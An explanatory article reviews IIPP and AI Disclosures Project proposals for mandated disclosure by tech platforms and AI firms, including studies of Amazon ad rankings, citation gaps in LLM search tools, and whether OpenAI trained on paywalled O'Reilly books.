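# IIPP proposals for mandated disclosures by platforms and AI companies

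## Proposals for platform companies, 2021 to 2023

Since 2021, a small group of authors linked to the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) at University College London has argued that governments should make large technology companies publish some of the figures they use to run their products, such as each product's monthly user numbers and how the company makes money from that use. The group began with platforms like Google Search, Amazon and Facebook. Two of its members later applied the idea to companies that build AI, and in 2024 they founded the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit research organisation.

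The economist Mariana Mazzucato is IIPP's founding director. Tim O'Reilly founded and runs O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher and online training company, and became a visiting professor at the institute. Ilan Strauss was IIPP's head of digital economy by the time all three contributed to *Can the US Rein in Big Tech?* (Bradford, O'Reilly et al., 2023). Josh Ryan-Collins, also of UCL, co-wrote the group's 2021 report and 2023 journal article.

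O'Reilly was asking for disclosure before the group formed. In *Antitrust regulators are using the wrong tools to break up Big Tech* (2019), he wrote that regulators lacked information about the supply side of the big online marketplaces, meaning the businesses that sell through them. By October 2020 he was leading a UCL project on "rent-seeking algorithms", as he notes in *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, an archive of his work.

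### What companies already have to report

The group mostly proposes changes to Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets and enforces their reporting rules. Much of a 10-K is prose, including the description of the business, the legal proceedings and the risk factors, which A-Team Insight lists among the required disclosures. An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K covers these sections. The rest is financial statements, which follow the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB).

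Outsiders can learn little from company-wide totals about a firm with dozens of businesses, so the standards include segment reporting rules, which set out the parts of a company for which it must publish separate results. The present approach dates from 1997, according to BDO's *Segment Reporting Under ASC 280*. Its principle is that outsiders should see a company "through the eyes of management", a phrase also used in EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), a guide for accountants. The company therefore starts from its own internal structure rather than a regulator's list of products.

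The company first identifies its operating segments. Foroohar (2021), in *Big Tech is playing a financial shell game*, a Financial Times column about the group's first report, gives the conditions: the unit earns revenue and incurs expenses, the chief executive regularly reviews its results, and separate financial information about it exists. The company must then report a segment separately if it reaches 10% of the combined revenue, profit or loss, or assets of all operating segments. PwC stresses that passing any one of these tests is enough. If the reported segments bring in less than 75% of total revenue, the company has to add more until they reach 75% (AccountingTools, *Segment reporting definition*).

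Companies have most of their discretion in the first step. The 10% test does not apply to a product that the company has never recognised as an operating segment, however large the product is. Companies may also combine similar segments, but Deloitte's *Evaluate Operating Segments for Aggregation* warns that SEC staff keep challenging this where the top decision-maker receives profit figures for the smaller units.

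### The 2021 diagnosis

In December 2021 Strauss, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins published *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragons*, based on a year of research paid for by the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. They argued that the 10-K rules help the five largest technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) conceal market power. In *Big tech must stop hiding*, published in the Gulf Times, Mazzucato and Strauss traced the problem to two features of the platform business.

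Platforms often give a service away to build an audience and earn their money elsewhere, through advertising, fees or subscriptions. Reporting rules based on revenue and profit reveal little about these free services. Alphabet, Google's parent, had at least nine products with more than a billion monthly users each, including YouTube, Android, Chrome, Gmail and Google Maps. Its 10-K gave an aggregate advertising category and a few figures for YouTube and Google Cloud, but did not show how many people used Chrome or for how long.

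The other feature is diversification. Apple defines its segments by geography, so its 10-K reports results by region and does not have to give the profit of the App Store, through which Apple sells other developers' software. Foroohar reports that Alphabet historically justified not treating YouTube as a segment by saying that its chief executive did not review YouTube's results, and that Apple said discrete financial information on the App Store's profitability did not exist. Each company was arguing that the business failed one of the conditions for an operating segment, in which case the 10% test would not apply. Foroohar found Alphabet's reason hard to believe, since YouTube is the largest video platform in the world.

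The larger the company, the larger a business can be and still fall below the 10% threshold. Mazzucato and Strauss noted that a product line with more than $20 billion in sales could do so, and they suspected that Amazon had kept the full scale of its cloud business from competitors for longer than the rules should have allowed.

In an opinion piece for The Information, a technology news site, O'Reilly called the 10% requirement "weakly enforced and typically ignored". The accounting study *Hidden Figures* offers some support, finding that companies with several segments left out key mandated items about half the time. But those items were missing from segments that companies did report, which is a different failure from never reporting YouTube as a segment. According to EY, SEC staff still raise the identification and merging of segments in letters to companies. Apple, which reports its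 segments by geography, is using latitude that the standard gives it. If the standard allows that choice, stricter enforcement alone would not reveal the App Store's profit, which is a better argument for changing the rule than weak enforcement is.

### Four disclosures and two thresholds

The fullest version of the remedy came in the Oxford Review of Economic Policy. Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Big Tech*, proposed four kinds of mandatory disclosure in 10-K reports or their equivalents:

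- the operating metrics that a company uses internally, such as monthly active users, on which its market share and its earnings rest;
- its free products, which profit-and-loss reporting misses;
- its monetization processes, meaning how it makes money from users' data and attention;
- results product by product, through a revision of the segment rules.

The duty would first apply to digital "gatekeepers", a term from EU competition policy for platforms that other businesses must go through to reach customers. It would later become part of the reporting standards for all digital platforms. The stated purpose was to support antitrust and regulatory oversight. According to the proposal, a regulator who suspects an abuse of market power has to start almost from scratch in each case, relying on whistleblowers, court documents and outside estimates of web traffic.

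Operating metrics are the easiest of the four to understand. Executives at these companies track user engagement, the cost of acquiring a customer and the revenue a customer will bring over time, and they sometimes give investors user counts on earnings calls. They do not systematically include such figures in the 10-K, where they bear greater legal responsibility for accuracy. Monetization is harder to turn into a reporting line, and a company could satisfy a loosely worded requirement with an uninformative paragraph about "relevant advertising". Yet monetization is the disclosure closest to the authors' main worry, that a dominant platform earns "algorithmic attention rents" by steering users' attention for its own benefit.

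Policy Brief 26, which O'Reilly's archive dates to June 2023, connected the four items. In it, the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose asked for disclosures about the customers who pay for each product, the users who get it free or at a subsidy, and the process that connects the two groups. For a search engine, that would mean figures on the people who search and on the advertisers, and an account of how searches lead to advertising sales. O'Reilly also quotes an argument from the same month that technology shares made up 27.3% of the value of the US stock market, roughly as much as materials, energy, utilities and industrials combined, while the 10-K still reflected an economy of physical assets.

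Two thresholds would determine which products the rules cover. Companies would have to disclose operating metrics for any product above a minimum number of monthly active users. Foroohar describes separate minimums for end users and business users, but neither Foroohar's column nor Mazzucato and Strauss's article specifies a number. Companies would also have to disclose detailed financial results for any product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue. Foroohar's version also covers products with $5 billion in profit or loss. Mazzucato and Strauss said the financial requirement would reveal the finances of Apple's AirPods and Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

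The $5 billion rule would make a difference for a hypothetical company with $300 billion in revenue, $20 billion of it from one product.

| Test | All segments | 10% line | The product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit | $90 billion | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Assets | $400 billion | $40 billion | $25 billion |

The product falls below every threshold, so the company may leave it in a residual category, provided that its reported segments bring in at least $225 billion, or 75% of the total. BDO points out that companies must also make some company-wide disclosures about products and services, so the product's sales might still appear, alone or grouped with similar products, but its $6 billion profit would not have to. The product is at four times the proposed rule's threshold, so under that rule the company would have to publish its detailed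 financials.

The fixed $5 billion threshold is aimed at companies with more than $50 billion in revenue, because below that size the existing test of 10 per cent of revenue is already stricter. It does not capture a browser with a billion users and no sales of its own, so the proposal also needs the user threshold, and the missing number for that threshold matters.

Foroohar says the $5 billion rule is meant to remove management's discretion over what to call a segment, but it would remove only some of it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the App Store is a product or one feature of a larger services business. A product that shares engineers, data centres and customers with six others also has no single true profit, because the figure depends on how the company divides the common costs. A workable rule would need to define both a product and its profit.

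### Would disclosure cost little?

Mazzucato and Strauss argued that mandatory disclosure would not burden the companies, because they already use data on users to judge how their products are doing. This is persuasive for a count of monthly users, since a company that can give the number on an earnings call can also put it in a filing. The heavier legal responsibility for a 10-K makes it worth reading, but it also means the company would have to take more care and spend more to prepare it.

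The argument is weaker for product-level profit. If Apple was right that separate figures for the App Store did not exist, the rule would require it to create a new set of accounts. If Apple was wrong, the App Store already met one of the conditions for an operating segment, and part of the case for a new rule is instead a case for enforcing the existing one. The authors' claim about cost was about operating data and should not be applied to all four disclosures.

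Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, told the SEC that risk-factor sections had become much longer and more complex. This complaint about existing disclosures also applies to the monetization item, which could easily produce more boilerplate, but hardly to a table of user numbers.

Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection, because rivals may use the figures a company publishes. In *Operational Reporting By Online Services*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on platform reporting in general, Lai, Shiffman and Wanless (2023) supported much broader disclosure than IIPP did. But they would leave product-testing research out of reports, and they wanted careful decisions about how much detail on algorithms each audience should see. A 10-K is public, so it cannot give different audiences different levels of detail. For the IIPP authors, however, informing competitors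 is part of the benefit. O'Reilly complained in The Information that hidden divisions grow until it is too late for regulators or competitors to respond. On this view, what a company calls competitive harm is just earlier competition. That is plausible for a dominant product's profit margin, but much less so for the details of how a ranking system works.

Lai and colleagues also note that when companies choose the method, scope and content of their own reports, the results are unstandardised and can omit whole regions. The IIPP proposal has a similar problem. Disclosure costs little because each company hands over the metric it already uses, but two companies may define an "active" user differently, and either can change its definition when the old one becomes embarrassing. A common definition would make the figures comparable but require new counting work, so the hope of comparing market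 shares conflicts with the claim of low cost. Lai and colleagues wanted an independent body to audit platform reports. They also warned that a handful of international companies could face differing rules from dozens of countries. A single US filing would not create that burden by itself but could add to it.

*Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure* (Harper 2022), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, focuses mainly on privacy. Jim Harper, of the American Enterprise Institute, was criticizing a different measure, a bill that would have made platforms open data to approved researchers. He compared it to a public agency installing cameras in people's homes, where safeguards may reduce abuse but the residents have still lost control. The comparison does not apply to a 10-K that says how many people used Gmail in March, because a total reveals nothing about any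 individual user. Harper's warning that governments could misuse a power to compel disclosure applies somewhat better. He thought an open-ended mandate for "transparency" unwise and possibly unconstitutional, but a fixed list of figures in a long-established filing is far narrower than that.

One difficulty with using the 10-K is that it exists to inform investors, while the IIPP proposals were mainly meant to inform regulators. A taxonomy published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) distinguishes three functions of disclosure rules: informing investors, changing how firms behave, and informing everyone else. The first is the uncontroversial baseline, but the taxonomy treats the three as compatible, and a disclosure that serves other audiences can still matter to investors. User numbers are a good example, because advertising revenue depends on them. The investor case is harder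 to make for a small product that dominates its market but barely affects the parent company's earnings.

### Rules adopted since

The EU has gone furthest on user counts. Its Digital Services Act, a law on how online services deal with content, required the platforms in scope to publish how many monthly active users they had in the EU by February 2023 and to update the figure at least every six months. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2023) reports that the European Commission first used the figures in April 2023, when it designated 17 very large platforms and two very large search engines, all above 45 million monthly users, for stricter supervision. A platform covered from the start owed its eighth count by August 2026.

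This is good evidence that companies can publish user numbers for each service, and it supplies the kind of figure that the 2021 proposal left blank. It otherwise falls well short of the proposal, because the counts cover only the EU and do not include time spent, revenue or profit. The law also covers only online platforms and search engines, so it does not require figures for a browser like Chrome or an email service like Gmail, both of which are on the proposal's list of billion-user products.

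In the United States, FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023) requires a company to publish the significant expenses of each reported segment if its chief decision-maker regularly receives them. The company must also give that person's title and explain how he or she uses the segment profit figure. Its interim reports must include the information on segment profit and assets that it previously gave only annually. The annual requirements apply to financial years beginning after 15 December 2023 and the interim ones to periods in years beginning after 15 December 2024, so both apply to public companies in 2026.

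FASB's amendments do not change the rules to which the IIPP authors objected, which cover how a company identifies its operating segments, merges them and applies the 10% thresholds. A company with geographic segments now has to say more about its costs in each region but still does not have to publish the profit of its app store. Naming the decision-maker might make a defence like Alphabet's over YouTube a little easier to question.

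The background to FASB's decision is awkward for the proposal because investors, the 10-K's intended readers, were generally not asking for an end to management discretion. A 2012 review had found them generally satisfied with segment notes, though about a third were somewhat dissatisfied. Later consultation showed continued support for starting from management's own view of the company. Many investors did want more segment information, but they backed more detail on expenses.

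Neither change puts user numbers into the 10-K. Regulation S-K would be the obvious place to require them, but the SEC is reviewing that rulebook. Gunderson Dettmer's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins ordered the review to limit required disclosure to material information, broadly what a reasonable investor would consider important. The SEC had not yet proposed any amendments when Mondaq's *Revisiting Regulation S-K* summarised the public comments in spring 2026.

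## Extending disclosure from platforms to AI, 2023 to 2025

The 10-K proposals covered how many people use a platform's products and how the company earns money from them. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents* (2023), O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato examined the step between the two, where a company decides what each user sees first. They argued that this control over attention is itself a source of profit. According to *Algorithmic Rents*, Cambridge University Press's webinar page about the paper, the three wanted governments to make platforms publish the metrics they use to allocate and sell attention.

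### How a ranking earns a rent

Economic rent is income above the competitive market rate that comes from an advantage in ownership, information or power. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, explained how platforms come to collect it. A search engine or online marketplace offers far more than anyone can look through, so people rely on its ranking. At first the company ranks results by relevance, quality and price, because good results attract users, who learn to trust the top of the page.

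Growth then slowed, with the share of US adults using the internet stuck at 83% in 2013 and 2014, and the large platforms needed another way to increase their profits. They could sell the top positions to advertisers because users would keep clicking there out of habit. Sellers who had earned a high position through quality or low prices now had to pay for it, and they passed some of the cost on to customers. By O'Reilly's account, only four of the first twenty products on a typical Amazon search page were unpaid, or "organic", results.

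A regulator who looks only at prices may miss this, because searching is free. Strauss (2024), in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, suggested using the platform's organic ranking as the benchmark instead. The regulator would compare the results the company's own algorithm ranked highest with those the company displayed, which requires data on ranking, screen position and clicks. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, similarly defined dominance as a platform's ability to disregard the full information in its ecosystem and still profit. One weakness is that the company also writes the organic algorithm and could tilt it towards its own products.

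### The Amazon study

Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Clicks*, tested the theory on Amazon's Marketplace. They identified the three most-clicked products in each of more than 2,000 product searches and estimated how far price, quality and screen position predicted clicks. More prominent products got more clicks even when they cost more or had worse ratings. Among the first five results, typically four of them ads, neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly changed what users chose. The later journal version reports only that users were less sensitive to price and relevance among those results. Among the most-clicked products, the ads cost 17% more than the organic results and ranked about a third lower by Amazon's own measure.

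This is good evidence that a product's position matters and that Amazon can sell that position. It is weaker evidence of harm, because clicks don't always lead to purchases and the study could not show what the same shoppers would have bought on a page without ads. Some advertised products may also have been better than their rank suggested, for example if they were new and had few reviews.

Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, dealt with harm more directly, using data on over a million Amazon searches from 2022. The price gap was almost the same, with top sponsored products costing 16% more than their organic counterparts. Yu then modelled Amazon without the ads. If Amazon kept its sales commission unchanged, consumer surplus (the value consumers get beyond what they pay) would rise by 12.6% and sellers' profits by 14.1%. But Yu predicted that Amazon would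 raise its commission by 4.7 percentage points to make up for the lost advertising revenue, leaving consumers 4.3% and sellers 8.4% worse off than with the ads. Yu concluded that a cap on the number of ads could be a better policy than a ban.

A regulator with figures on ads alone could therefore decide on the wrong response. Yu's study also shows how much outsiders can learn without mandated disclosure, mostly by collecting public search results. But Amazon adjusts its ad auctions using relevance scores that Yu could not see, so Yu had to assume in the model that sellers' bids alone decided the order.

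### Accounting standards as a model for AI

O'Reilly had already applied the argument to AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023) now has a June date on his company's website, but ArnoldIT's blog post *AI Legislation* (2023) quoted it on 20 April.

The essay compares AI oversight with financial reporting, which combines FASB's detailed standards with SEC enforcement and outside auditors. AI had nothing similar. Dozens of organisations had published principles such as "avoid unfair bias", but these did not specify what a company would do if, say, its facial recognition was less accurate for some skin colours. O'Reilly compared such principles to an accounting rule requiring companies to report their "true financial condition" without defining it. He wanted an independent standards body for AI, regulators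 to enforce its standards, and auditors with the power to investigate.

Developers would start by reporting the methods they already used to measure and control their systems. These included using human feedback to train models to avoid bias and hate speech, collecting data on how people used the models, and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies also filtered models' output and defended the models against prompts written to get around their controls. O'Reilly wanted companies to report all this regularly, in a consistent form, to regulators and the public. Unlike most financial reporting rules, the duty would probably have to cover much smaller companies as well as publicly listed ones. He also supported a public ledger of incidents, so that people could learn of a failure before the next report.

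O'Reilly argued for putting reports before detailed rules partly on historical grounds. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to manage their own businesses, and regulators later made such methods compulsory. He expected AI standards to develop the same way, with companies publishing their methods, best practices emerging and regulators then requiring them. Regulators who started with rules would have to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but impractical ideas. He also thought AI's wider social effects were hard to predict, and doubted that pausing car production in 1908 would have revealed how mass production would affect society.

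The comparison is weakest on measurement, because companies' accounts share a unit, money, and AI safety has no equivalent. If a developer reports that it blocked fewer harmful requests this quarter, the cause could be fewer such requests or a worse filter. Someone would also have to set common definitions, as with user counts in the 10-K, before best practice had emerged. *AI Regulation*, a legal essay on four leading US proposals, including disclosure, examines whether they are technically and institutionally feasible and cautions against a rush to heavy regulation. O'Reilly shared that caution, but his own proposal would also have to be feasible in both respects.

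In 2024 he also argued that regulators should record what good behaviour looked like before AI companies' incentives changed, because the companies were still competing for users and had reason to treat them well. In his slides, Strauss predicted more bluntly that the makers of large language models would have to degrade quality to become profitable. Early records would be useful even if that prediction was wrong, because regulators could not reconstruct them later.

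### The AI Disclosures Project

On 18 July 2024 the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) announced a new programme led by O'Reilly and Strauss. SSRC's *Launching the AI Disclosures Project* (2024) described the programme's purpose as developing best practices for what firms disclose about their use of AI models. According to Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024), O'Reilly and Strauss repeated a claim from O'Reilly's essay that nobody could align AI products with society's objectives without corporate disclosure and auditing.

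The project's funders were the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which had also funded the platform research. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, described the goal as a set of "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", a name that deliberately echoes the accounting standards. The word "management" reflects the project's focus on how companies run AI as a business. The project was less interested in labels telling consumers that AI had produced a text or picture, which the AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) called a very narrow idea of disclosure.

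According to SSRC, Mazzucato helped O'Reilly set up the research on algorithmic rents, and she co-wrote the platform papers. She did not co-write the project's papers on training data and securities reporting, so the later AI proposals cannot be attributed to her. Strauss kept an honorary fellowship at IIPP. According to Code for Society's *AI Disclosures Project* page, the project later moved to another host and turned towards the design of AI markets.

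Its founding claim was that AI governance focused on what models can do and how bad actors might misuse them, and neglected the risks that companies create when they commercialize AI. A model that behaves well in a laboratory test may cause harm in a companion app whose owner profits from long conversations. A developer's own chatbot may also have safeguards that are missing from products other businesses build on the same model.

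### What AI researchers publish

The project tried to measure this neglect in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The team used keywords and then an OpenAI model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the team split the credit in proportion to each institution's number of authors.

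The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. A search of titles and abstracts for eight high-risk areas and contexts, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, matched only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Adjusted for authorship, the counts for misinformation were 8 company papers and 53 university papers. For behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery, they were 6 and 16, and none of those papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

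The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just those on safety, so it does not mean that 96% of their safety research ignored these areas. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%. They also published almost as many papers on hallucinations and other errors (24 against 28), despite publishing fewer than half as many papers overall. The keyword method is also crude. The medical search used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician" and could easily miss a paper on diagnosis. The study also excluded system cards, the reports in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks.

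The small difference between companies and universities counts against the claim that commercial incentives explain the gap, since universities do not sell chatbots. Strauss and his co-authors offered another explanation for the universities: outside researchers cannot get the data. They have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few released collections of chats, while companies can see how people use their products every day.

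They proposed access to records of deployed systems, including event logs, traces of how the system handled a request, and details of the model version. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would receive some legal protection. Unlike a 10-K, this arrangement could keep sensitive details from rivals. The paper count supports the proposal only indirectly, because it cannot show that researchers would study these risks if they had the logs.

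### Pages read and pages credited

The project's work on AI search demonstrates a missing figure more directly. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied tools that look up web pages before answering a question. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a service that gives the same query to two models. The answers came from 11 models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

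For each answer, the authors counted the different pages in the tool's search log and subtracted the number the answer cited. They called the difference the attribution gap. They ignored citations that led nowhere or to pages missing from the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
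| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Expected gap, standard query | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that multiplies the chance of a gap by its expected size when there is one. The model assumes a current affairs question with five search results. Sonar typically read ten pages, so its actual gap was often larger, with a median of five.

GPT-4o seems to cite nearly every page it reads, but the researchers suspected that OpenAI's logs left out most of the pages the answer did not cite. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that were not in its log, although some of those may have come from its training data. If the logs did omit uncited pages, OpenAI got the best score by disclosing the least. This is the study's most useful result for the disclosure argument, because outsiders cannot compare companies until all of them keep the same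 kind of log.

The study also compared pairs of models answering the same query. For every extra page a model read, it cited between 0.19 and 0.45 more pages, depending on the model. Differences among models from the same company were much larger than differences between companies, so developers appear to have considerable control over how much their tools cite. The study did not test whether the cited pages supported the answers, and more citations are not necessarily better ones.

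The proposed remedy was a standard search trace. Each page would keep a stable identifier and a relevance score from the search through to the final answer. Anyone with the trace could list the pages the tool had read and check which it had credited, and publishers could use the counts to negotiate payment. Software for recording such traces already exists. An auditor would still have to check that companies had not removed parts of them, as the researchers suspected OpenAI had done.

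The data do not fully support their description of the gap as "exploitation". They treated every logged page as relevant, but a tool may open a page, find nothing useful and reasonably leave it out. They also counted answers without a search as exploitation, reasoning that the model was relying on its training data, but a request for a short story may not need a web page. The study did not measure publishers' lost traffic or income. O'Reilly, a co-author, also has a publisher's interest in being paid for content. He and his colleagues used books published by his company in their separate study of OpenAI's training data.

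### Capability testing

People who want capability testing to come first reasonably object that regular reports arrive too late for the worst risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator needs to know before the model is released, and data on users or citations won't help. O'Reilly conceded part of this point in 2023, when he warned that small models that can run on a laptop could spread irreversibly, and accepted that such "one way door" decisions might need rules ahead of industry practice.

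The project answered that tests before release also have blind spots. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argued that benchmarks cover only what researchers already know how to measure, and that the next model's training data almost certainly includes the test data. A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it and on how people use it over time, which laboratory tests can only partly reproduce.

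Regulators could often use both outside testing and continuing reports. O'Reilly suggested that an outside laboratory might test AI products, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical devices. O'Reilly Media's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* proposed continuing reports on whether models are getting better or worse at managing the risks already identified. For instance, a developer could publish how often a model refused to write malicious software in tests, and later report how often real users got around the refusals. The two approaches conflict when a company wants to release a model before anyone has tested it for a dangerous capability. If the company lets people download the model, later reports may reveal the mistake, but the company cannot get the copies back.

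## Testing whether OpenAI trained on paywalled books, 2025 to 2026

The search study had logs to work from, but AI companies publish no comparable record of the texts they use to train a model, so outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether a particular book was among them. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), written for the AI Disclosures Project, tried to determine whether OpenAI had trained its models on the paywalled parts of O'Reilly Media books.

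Tim O'Reilly had a financial interest in the answer because his company sells the books. It also lent them to the researchers, and the O'Reilly Foundation helped pay for the work. O'Reilly recalls that in April 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him about training GPT-4 on his company's books. He says he told Altman he could license them only if OpenAI tracked their use and paid the authors, and that Altman never got back to him. These ties don't invalidate the results, and the team published its code, but they are a good reason to examine the study's design closely.

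### The design

The researchers split 34 O'Reilly Media books from 2020 to 2024 into 13,962 paragraphs of roughly 120 words. For every book, the publisher offers a free online preview of chapters one and four in full and the first 1,500 characters of each other chapter. The researchers called this the public text. They called the rest, which readers could see only by paying, non-public text.

They then gave the models a multiple-choice quiz called DE-COP, which Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had developed and tried on 165 other books. It is a form of membership inference, a test that estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. For each paragraph, another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote three paraphrases. The researchers gave the OpenAI model the original and the paraphrases as options A to D and asked it to pick the passage that came word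 for word from the book. Models tend to choose some letters more often than others, so the researchers repeated the question with the four passages in all 24 possible orders. For GPT-4o alone, that comes to about 263,000 questions.

Random guessing picks the original 25% of the time. A capable model does much better even on a book that wasn't in its training data, because it can often distinguish human prose from a machine's paraphrase. As a baseline, the researchers therefore used books published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to OpenAI, no data entered the training set. If GPT-4o picked the original more often in books from before the cutoff than in later books, they took that as a sign that it had been trained on the earlier books.

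The researchers left out books published in the cutoff year to keep the two groups apart. They also set aside two books to correct for the models' preference for certain answer letters. That left 19 earlier books and 5 later ones for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which share a cutoff of October 2023. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a cutoff of September 2021, it left 7 earlier books and 19 later ones.

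### What 0.82 means

The researchers averaged each book's quiz results into one score and then calculated an AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the earlier books from the later ones. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one earlier and one later book, in which the earlier book has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With 19 earlier books and 5 later ones, there are 95 pairs. GPT-4o's AUROC on non-public text was 0.82, so the earlier book had the higher score in about 78 of them.

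| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later books | 19 and 5 | 19 and 5 | 7 and 19 |
| Originals picked in later books | 78% | 57% | 31% |
| AUROC, non-public text | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 95% interval, non-public text | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.83 | 0.28 to 0.77 |
| AUROC, public text | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An AUROC of 0.82 describes how the two groups rank against each other, not the probability that OpenAI trained on the books. The estimate is also fragile because there are only five later books, and each is in 19 pairs and accounts for a fifth of the result. This is largely why the interval is so wide.

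GPT-4o's score for single paragraphs was 0.64 on non-public text, with a much narrower interval of 0.63 to 0.66. The estimate is less precise than this interval suggests, because the thousands of paragraphs come from the same 24 books. If one of the later books is unusually hard, all of its paragraphs will be affected.

The researchers drew three main conclusions from these figures: GPT-4o recognised many paywalled books, it recognised paywalled text far better than free text, and OpenAI's use of non-public data had grown significantly since GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last of these is weak. It compares 0.54 with 0.82, but the intervals overlap and the earlier books differ, seven titles from 2020 in one case and 19 from 2020 to 2022 in the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also not much better than chance at the quiz itself, so the test might have missed books that OpenAI did use. (The paper's text sometimes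 gives this model's public and non-public scores the wrong way round. The table has them in the right order.)

### How sure the researchers could be

The AI Disclosures Project announced the study on 1 April in *Did OpenAI train on copyrighted book content?* (2025), whose summary said that OpenAI "likely did". The Social Science Research Council's announcement described the question and the method without giving an answer. The paper was more cautious than the project's summary. It concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o on non-public, copyrighted content, but its discussion called the finding preliminary and pointed to the small sample of books.

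Rosenblat and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew books at random from their sample, then paragraphs at random within each book, and recalculated the score, repeating the process 1,000 times. For GPT-4o on non-public text, even the low end of the resulting interval, 0.60, is above chance, so the difference between the groups is probably real. Bootstrapping cannot show whether training caused the difference or something else that changed between 2022 and 2024 did.

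The researchers chose the later group of books with some care, leaving out second editions, for example, because OpenAI might have trained on a nearly identical first edition. But they used only Claude to write the paraphrases, so the study cannot show whether the result depends on Claude's style.

The claim that GPT-4o knew the paywalled text better than the free text has weaker support. Its score of 0.64 on public text has an interval of 0.36 to 0.93, which covers most of the interval for its 0.82 on non-public text. The gap is also hard to interpret because the free previews include the opening of every chapter. "In this chapter" was the most common three-word phrase in the public text, and the researchers suggested that such formulaic prose might be harder for a model to memorize.

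Doubts about the gap do not rule out that OpenAI trained on the books. A company that trained on complete copies would have used both kinds of text, and its model might well recognise them equally. A bigger problem is that the earlier books would also score higher if older books were easier for the model, whether or not OpenAI had trained on them.

The researchers used GPT-4o Mini to try to rule out changes in language or subject matter as the cause of GPT-4o's high score. The two models have the same cutoff, so the researchers expected such changes to raise Mini's score too, but it was close to chance. The control is imperfect because a smaller model might be worse at detecting such changes as well as at memorizing books. Mini's score is also very uncertain, with an interval on non-public text that reaches 0.83, just above GPT-4o's 0.82. Its low score is therefore not a convincing reason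 to dismiss the books' age as an explanation.

### Can such a test prove training?

Other researchers had already identified this problem with membership inference in general. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods on models whose training data was public, so they could check the results. They drew the seen and unseen texts from the same sources and found that the methods barely beat chance, with an AUROC below 0.6 in almost every test. Developers usually train on a huge dataset about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. Seen and unseen text also overlap. In an average Wikipedia sample from outside the training set, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training set. Duan and colleagues attributed the success reported in earlier studies to differences in date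 between the seen and unseen texts.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much those differences can matter. They built simple classifiers that used only the words in each passage and never queried the model under test. On a set of older books and books from 2023 onwards, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91, better than the best published method, which did query the model. It still reached 0.80 when no author appeared in both its training and test material. They expected the book collection used to develop DE-COP to have the same flaw because it was an extension of this one, but they did not test it.

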